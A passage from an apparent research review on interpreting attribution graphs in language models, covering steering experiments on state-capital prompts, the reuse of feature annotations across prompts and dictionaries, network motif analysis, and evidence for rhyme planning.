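Birardi and Paulo compared human and automatic groups of features on the Dallas graph because only that graph had a public human annotation. For prompts about the other 49 states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and activating Dallas features. The suppressed features always came from the automatic method, and only the choice of Dallas features varied.

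| Features activated | States redirected, out of 49 | Average number per run | Median strength found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 | 4.1 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 21 | 6.9 |
| Human groups with names shuffled | 0 | 3.4 | None |

The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to show that either kind of group is better. The human groups worked for Missouri and North Dakota, where the automatic ones failed, so there must be at least four states where only the automatic groups worked.

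The automatic annotation has 458 features and the human one has 21, but each run activates only some of them, so it is fairer to compare the active features per run, 96.5 and 4.0. The human groups got almost the same result with about a twenty-fourth as many features and a lower typical strength, which makes them better for someone who wants a short explanation of the answer. However, the automatic groups don't take hours of human work to make, and they exist for all 50 states.

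A swap that uses a larger set of features can also succeed in more ways. Among 96 features, a few that promote "Austin" might produce most of the effect while the others are irrelevant or even wrongly labelled. Birardi and Paulo could check this by limiting the automatic groups to four features per run, or by removing features one at a time until the swap fails. Without such a check, a successful swap supports the group as a whole but not each label in it.

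The dictionaries may also differ. The human graph that Hanna and colleagues link to uses per-layer transcoders, while the automatic method uses cross-layer ones. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers, so multiplying it by 4 doesn't necessarily change the model as much as multiplying a per-layer feature by 4. The strengths in the table are therefore only roughly comparable.

The main text calls the condition with no successes a random control, but the appendix describes it as the human features with their group names shuffled. The shuffling tests whether it matters which name goes with which feature, and apparently it does. The result doesn't show how often 21 features from elsewhere in the graph would work.

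The most important complication is that the influential features' success depended heavily on using labels and trying several combinations. In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo used the automatic labels to divide these features into city, state and capital groups, then tried all seven combinations of the groups. The 21 most influential features succeeded for 63% of states, the top 100 for 69% and the top 200 for 82%. Without the labels and the combinations, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

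Birardi and Paulo consider the later version the fair one because a control for the labels shouldn't use them. But that version removed both the labels and the extra attempts, so the labels alone may not explain the drop from 82% to 2%. The missing control would randomly divide the same influential features into three groups and test the same seven combinations.

The earlier result also suggests that ranking by influence finds many of the right features. About 90% of the top 21 were in one of the eight automatic groups. Grouping may help mainly by identifying which of these features to leave out, since activating the city features often made swaps fail. For authors, adding the character groups to the book and author groups reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%.

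### Steering outside the normal range

A transcoder feature is never negative when the model runs normally, and it rarely reaches 20 times its usual value. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples, or activations well above the usual level, to change the answer. They suspect they had to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but pushing activations outside their normal range can also produce an answer in a way the model never would by itself.

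Birardi and Paulo saw signs of this. When they tried to change Ohio's capital to Oklahoma's at a strength of 20, the model's output began with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of computer code. The same swap worked at a strength of 5. Of 42 failed swaps with Oklahoma as the target, 37 worked when the strength was lowered to 5. Raising the strength above 20 did not fix any of 80 near misses in three domains.

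They also measured how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. In 30 tests on state capitals, no swap succeeded when the divergence was 12 or more, and only 7 of the 19 tests below 12 succeeded. A high divergence is a useful warning sign of extreme damage, but a lower one doesn't show that the model is behaving normally.

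A more convincing test would start near a feature's activation in ordinary text and increase it gradually. If "Sacramento" becomes steadily more likely while the text stays coherent, the California features probably do something similar in normal use. The evidence is much weaker if "Sacramento" appears only at one extreme strength. The human Dallas groups did well by this standard, since they typically worked at about twice the normal activation in the search.

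The graph also becomes less reliable when the change is large or the path is long. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over the following layers. Predictions about the next step are therefore more reliable than predictions about the final answer, though most demonstrations report the final answer.

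Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo let attention change in their tests. This shows what the whole model does, but a swap might fail because of an attention effect that the graph cannot show.

### When other circuits pass the same test

A successful intervention doesn't show that a circuit is the only good explanation. In the Dallas comparison, the human and automatic groups passed nearly the same test, though they contained very different numbers of features. The two groups may describe one mechanism in more or less detail, or partly different mechanisms with the same effect on the answer. The number of successful swaps doesn't show which is true.

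A circuit hypothesis is harder to test when different dictionaries produce different graphs. On the Copenhagen prompt, per-layer and cross-layer graphs show different sequences of steps. Suppressing the Copenhagen features could make "Denmark" less likely whichever graph is right, so this test wouldn't distinguish between them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data and still use different mechanisms from the original model.

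A 2024 study by Miller and others, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how researchers remove components. Two teams studying the same model and prompt could therefore prefer different circuits because they switched features off in different ways.

To decide between two circuits, a researcher needs a test that should give a different result for each. Suppose one annotation shows "Dallas" activating "Texas", which then activates "Austin", while another shows "Dallas" activating "Texas" and "Austin" separately. Activating California features directly won't distinguish the two if those features can promote "Sacramento" in both circuits. A better test would activate features for Oakland but hold the state features at their Texas values. The answer should stay "Austin" if it depends entirely on the state,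 but "Sacramento" should become more likely if "Oakland" also promotes it through a separate route. Birardi and Paulo don't claim that their own tests fully identify the mechanism.

A failed intervention can also be misleading. Suppose "Austin" is 4 points ahead of its only serious rival in logit score, and the Texas group contributes 3 of those points. Suppressing the group leaves "Austin" 1 point ahead. Its probability relative to the rival falls from 98% to 73%, but "Austin" is still the model's answer. Anyone who looks only at the top answer would conclude that the Texas group does nothing. This may partly explain why most of the groups that Arora and colleagues switched off left "Austin" as the top answer.

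Some groups may also need a stronger intervention because they contain fewer features. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the only feature in a group for saying "A" as the second letter of an acronym, the model's answer hardly changed. The answer did change when they used a strength of −5. A group with six features had a clearer effect at the weaker strength.

Models can also compensate for an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues warn that components that were inactive at first could become active and reduce its effect. The original graph won't normally show these components, so someone who gets no effect from suppressing the Texas group can look for features that became more active afterwards, then suppress both. If "Austin" disappears only when both are off, the model was probably using the Texas features but could still produce "Austin" without them.

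## What can be reused from one graph to another

Annotating and testing a graph can take hours, and the result describes how one model handled one sentence. People may still want to reuse that work by reopening the same graph, applying its groups to a new prompt, transferring them to another dictionary or model, or using the annotation as reference data for judging other annotations.

A feature label stays valid in any graph that uses the same dictionary, because it describes how the feature behaves on text in general. A pinned node belongs to one token position in one prompt. A group's name describes the role its features play in that prompt, so it may not fit them in another prompt.

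### Reopening the same graph

This is the safest kind of reuse. The Dallas link from Hanna and colleagues brings back every pinned node and group.

Feature labels may have changed since a graph was annotated. A visitor who sees feature 5943 with its newer label, "cities", in a group named "capital cities" might think the annotator misread the label, but the annotator may have seen the older one.

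If the graph were lost, someone could recompute it from the prompt. The old node identifiers would still work with the same model and dictionary, but a stricter pruning threshold could remove some of the pinned nodes.

### Applying the groups to a new prompt

Small changes in wording are enough to break the pinned nodes. The Dallas link stores the "state" group at position 7 and the Texas group at position 9. Other researchers have used slightly different versions of the question, with different words in those positions:

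| Position | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | capital | the | Dallas |
| 7 | state | Dallas | capital |
| 9 | Dallas | none | none |
| 10 | is | none | none |

These positions are based on one token per word. A script that applied the old identifiers to the third version would look for the "state" features on "capital" and for the Texas features at a position that doesn't exist.

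Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the original prompt preserves more of the annotation. The text before the city is identical and information only moves forwards, so the features on "capital" and "state" have the same activations. The Texas features would probably be inactive, and the annotator would have to find California features for the same role. A two-word city such as Fort Smith would also move "is" to a later position.

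There is good evidence that the role itself carries over. Patel and colleagues changed the activations of the state and country groups that their pipeline had found in the capitals graphs. Switching a group off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activations made it more likely. This also worked on prompts that the model had got wrong.

Sometimes a single neuron can be reused too. Arora and colleagues took one neuron from the "say a capital" group they had found for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. They varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about capitals. On most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

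One way around the problem of positions is to track features instead of nodes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge in attribution graphs, keeps a fact fixed and varies the phrasing over $m$ prompts. For each prompt $p$, it adds up feature $i$'s scores at all positions and divides by the prompt's median to get $\Phi_i(p)$. It drops features that move in opposite directions on different prompts and combines the rest with a power mean:

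$$\text{MPD}_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With $\rho = 1/2$, the first feature's combined score is 1 and the second's is 0.25, so this setting favours features that recur. With $\rho = 2$, the first stays at 1 and the second rises to 2, which favours features that matter a lot for one phrasing. An annotator looking for a reusable circuit would want $\rho = 1/2$.

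Adding up the positions also loses information. Feature 15589 is in the Texas group on "Dallas" but in no group on "is", and a method that gives each feature a single score can't represent that difference.

### How much a paraphrase changes a circuit

Most of the measurements come from circuits that aren't built from dictionary features, so they are only indirect evidence about attribution graphs. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how models rate text on a scale. In one experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions for three tasks and traced the circuits again. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct edges across both.

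On a task about whether one statement follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for the original and reworded versions overlapped by 74.9%. Each circuit had 200 edges, and they shared about 171 of the 229 distinct edges between them. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random ones by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit about as much as using different examples did.

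This is encouraging, but each of these circuits summarises many pairs of examples. Each attribution graph is based on one prompt, so the graphs probably vary more than these circuits do.

*Query Circuits* (2025) comes closer to that case, because it finds a circuit for a single query by trying several paraphrases and keeping the most faithful result. For one randomly chosen query, the researchers compared several of these circuits with a general circuit averaged over 1,000 queries. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 of them (13%) appeared in every circuit. Adding circuits to the comparison can lower that number but not raise it, so it isn't comparable with the overlap between two circuits. The researchers call the result preliminary support for a shared core.

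*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) also reports a stable core of features across prompts, in attribution graphs. However, the overlap it reports, about 0.9 from the intermediate layers onwards, is between graphs traced from adjacent layers on the same prompt. Two such graphs can share nearly all of their earlier layers, so a high overlap is unsurprising and doesn't show that an annotation would still hold on a new prompt.

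What can be reused may also differ between early and late layers. Tests in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* that swapped one city or state for another suggested this split, but they covered only two circuits about capitals.

### Moving to another dictionary or model

A feature's number identifies it only within its own dictionary. Feature 15589 of layer 20 in the per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B is unrelated to the feature with the same number in the cross-layer transcoders. Switching between the two makes every identifier in the Dallas link useless, even though the model and prompt stay the same.

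To carry the Texas group over, an annotator has to find features in the new dictionary that do the same job. The annotator can run both dictionaries on the same text and look for features that are active on the same words. If the new dictionary splits one Texas feature into several, the annotator may have to match them as a set. NP-Feature-Compare, a tool by Melissa Wessel that Lin and colleagues highlighted in April 2026, helps by showing two features side by side. The group's name can then serve as a hypothesis about the new features, but someone still has to test it.

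Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features unlike any single neuron vary more between training runs, so even retraining the same kind of dictionary could make reuse between graphs harder.

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model. Neuron 8079 of layer 23 in Llama 3.1 8B is the same neuron for everyone, with no dictionary to replace and no transcoder error. Whether neurons could replace features depends on how small and readable their circuits are.

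There is good evidence that circuits made from neurons can be about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found this in subject-verb tests, comparing circuits with the same effect on the model's choice of verb, and got supporting results on two Gemma 2 models. They did not make this comparison with transcoders, which most attribution graphs use.

Readability is harder to judge. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". This supports the claim that roles can carry over from one graph to another even when nodes can't, but the researchers left out more than 90% of the neurons they traced.

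Patel and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit more directly by running their pipeline on Gemma-2-2B's neurons for the same 100 capitals prompts. They collected activating passages for each neuron from the same kind of text and calculated its promoted tokens in the same way. A neuron's meaning depends on whether its activation is positive or negative, so they wrote a separate description for each sign.

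| Units | Nodes per graph | Nodes grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. But they included more neurons to get a similar number of grouped nodes, and a larger graph contains more weak nodes that fit no group. On the 15 demonstration graphs, the pipeline also grouped a smaller share of features when it sorted more of them, with 54% of the top 50 grouped and 45% of the top 150. This is only a rough check because the prompts are different, but it suggests that graph size explains only part of the gap.

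They also show two graphs where the neuron version is missing groups. The Burlington graph has no group for Vermont, the step between the city and "Montpelier", and the Wilmington graph has none for Philadelphia or New Jersey. They don't report how many of the 100 neuron graphs contained the right state or country, so it's unclear how typical Burlington is. The pipeline also groups by label, which puts neurons with several meanings at a disadvantage. Grouping them by their effects, as *ADAG* does, might work better.

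### Looking for patterns in 99 graphs

Another approach is to ignore the labels and compare only the connections between nodes, which have the same format for every model and dictionary. Michael J. Kenney did this with his Circuit-Motifs program on 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and describes the results in *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*. The graphs cover nine categories, such as arithmetic, code and factual recall, and have between 24 and 433 nodes.

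For each graph, the program counts the 16 possible patterns of arrows among three nodes. It then rewires the graph at random 1,000 times, keeping the number of arrows into and out of each node, and compares the counts:

$$Z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{mean random count}}{\text{standard deviation of random counts}}$$

The feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B, was more common than expected in all 99 graphs, with an average $Z$ of 25.7. The Dallas graph has this structure because of its shortcut. Simple chains, from A to B to C, were more common than expected in 97% of graphs.

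Kenney's description of the control seems to conflict with his results. He says that arrows in the random graphs can only point from earlier to later layers, as in the real ones. No random graph could then contain a cycle, so the real graphs couldn't have fewer cycles than expected. Yet he reports that cycles were rarer than expected in 98% of graphs, which implies that the random graphs did contain some.

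If three nodes all have arrows between them, six of the eight ways to choose the directions are feedforward loops and the other two are cycles. In a graph that can't contain cycles, every such triangle is a feedforward loop, so the graph will have more of these loops than a random graph that can contain cycles. Some of the excess in the main result may therefore just reflect that information in a transformer moves forwards. LessWrong's automated filter also rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. That isn't evidence against the numbers, but it is another reason to rerun the analysis before relying on it.

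Kenney also found that the general pattern carried over from one kind of transcoder to another, but the characteristics of individual graphs did not. The size of $Z$ depends strongly on the size of the graph, so he rescaled each graph's 16 values to compare only their proportions. On 21 prompts traced with both kinds of transcoder in Claude Haiku, the overall profiles were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.981. But a prompt with relatively many loops in one version did not tend to have relatively many in the other.

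The profiles also do little to distinguish tasks. Every pair of categories had a similarity of at least 0.90, and graphs from the same category did not form distinct clusters. The graph for the Dallas question and one for "How do I make a bomb?" both contain many feedforward loops, even though the model recalls a fact in one and refuses in the other. Comparing models is even harder because Kenney had only one prompt that was traced on three models. Wiring patterns can be compared across almost any graphs only because they leave out most of what an annotator wants to know.

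### Planning ahead in rhymed verse

Researchers have reused some hypotheses far beyond the graph they came from. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They concluded that the model chooses possible rhymes in advance and writes the line to end with one of them.

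Outsiders can't repeat this on Haiku, so later studies have used open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same couplet to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions. First, it had to promote a later word. Second, suppressing it early had to change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word.

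No feature in the couplet met both conditions. Features that promoted "habit" had no effect until just before the model wrote the word. Nainani and colleagues think the model improvised, combining features for sounds with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab".

Their test is strict enough to reject a plan that left the next word unchanged but affected the rest of the line. It may also accept some doubtful cases. Nainani and colleagues found that the same model sometimes plans in programming tasks, and one example is a first-layer feature on "find" that promotes a "2" in a formula much later. If the instruction was to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", as seems likely, the model hadn't yet read which number to find at that word.

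In *What's the plan*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using a dictionary. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ight", subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

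That result alone doesn't prove planning. A model has to remember the sound of the first line's last word to rhyme with it, even if it picks the rhyming word at the last moment. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates, although the first line's topic hadn't changed. This is better evidence that the rhyme affects the words before it.

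The role of the newline has been less consistent across models. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan* (2026) found that most of the models it tested kept relying on the last word, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion. Information about the rhyme was present at the newline, but these models didn't use it to write the next line. An annotator who found such features could easily label them "planned rhyme" and be wrong about their role.

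*Planning or Improvisation* (2026) tried to reproduce the original finding with open cross-layer transcoders. In seven test settings, with 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines, changing features at the newline never moved the rhyme towards the target. The same changes worked when made just before the rhyming word. A test without features or transcoders also found nothing at the newline, so there probably wasn't a plan there that the transcoders had failed to capture.

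The negative result may not apply to larger models. *Planning or Improvisation* estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times as large as the models the paper tested. It also cites Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* for the finding that planning gets stronger in larger models. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it represents a word before writing it and that representation affects the output.

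Studies also disagree about which methods can reveal planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis* (2026) reports that six standard steering methods failed and only cross-layer transcoder features worked, whereas Maar and colleagues found that simple steering worked in many models. They may have been measuring different things, since the effect Maar and colleagues found everywhere was at the last word and the original claim was about the newline. Results that depend on a transcoder need particular care. In *Planning or Improvisation*, the size of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude depending on the dictionary, and the best steering strength varied by a factor of 25.

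A group of rhyme features would be hard to carry over to another graph even if the mechanism were the same. Lindsey and colleagues report that models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", and for the rhyme itself. They don't know whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split up a single rhyme feature. If the transcoder has split it, a different transcoder could split it differently.

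The later studies therefore support a broader claim than the original one, that in many models an upcoming rhyme influences the words that lead to it. But they don't justify copying the newline group from Haiku's graph to a small model's. Maar and colleagues also found that models use different attention heads for answering questions than for rhyming, so a rhyme circuit isn't a template for planning in general.

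The same caution applies to the "North Fork" graph, where Patel and colleagues interpreted river features in Gemma-2-2B as a sign of planning. To test this interpretation, someone could suppress those features before the model writes "Fork" and see whether "Flathead River" still follows.

### Using annotated graphs as reference data

People who build annotation tools need correct examples to compare against. The main public set is the 15 annotated graphs in circuit-tracer's demonstration notebook. Based on the averages Patel and colleagues report, these graphs have about 100 groups in total, containing about 500 feature nodes.

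All 15 graphs are for Gemma-2-2B, and no prompt is longer than nine words. The prompts cover only eight distinct topics if close variations are counted together. A developer who adjusts a tool on the French question about seasons and tests it on the Spanish one is using nearly the same example twice.

Even 15 independent graphs would give an imprecise estimate of a tool's success rate. If the tool succeeded on 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 96%.

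The examples are also probably easier than average. The researchers made them to demonstrate the library, so they had good reason to choose prompts with clear explanations. A tool that does well on them could still do badly on the many prompts where attribution graphs give little insight.

Each graph has one annotation, with no record of alternatives. If a tool leaves out a group that the annotator included, or adds one, we can't tell whether the difference is a mistake or a reasonable alternative. The unannotated graphs from Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* don't help, because a missing group there only means that nobody had looked for one yet.

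Patel and colleagues have published their own data, which covers far more prompts, but GPT-5 mini made the annotations. If they were used as the standard, other tools would score better by matching GPT-5 mini's annotations, even where it fails on arithmetic. Public examples are also weak tests because a newer language model may have seen them in training and could produce a Texas group for the Dallas graph from memory. New graphs kept private until after the test would avoid this.

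Better records would make each kind of reuse safer:

| Use | What the annotator should record |
|---|---|
| Reopening the graph | The exact tokens, the versions of the model, dictionary and software, all settings, and the labels as they read at the time |
| Trying a new prompt | Which features would count as the same role, decided in advance, and every prompt tried so far |
| Changing the dictionary or model | The text that activates each feature, and its activations on a shared sample for finding a match |
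| Judging other annotations | The question the annotator was trying to answer, the groupings they rejected, any second opinion, and all interventions with their controls |

Exact tokens matter even when a prompt contains an error. Patel and colleagues list one of the 15 prompts with "s'apelle" instead of "s'appelle". Correcting the spelling will produce a different graph and may change the position of every token after that word.

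The record of interventions should include the ones that failed. Someone who knows that the Texas features affected the answer for Dallas but not for Houston can look for the reason. If the annotator reports only the Dallas result, the next person may assume that the features affect the answer for any city in Texas.
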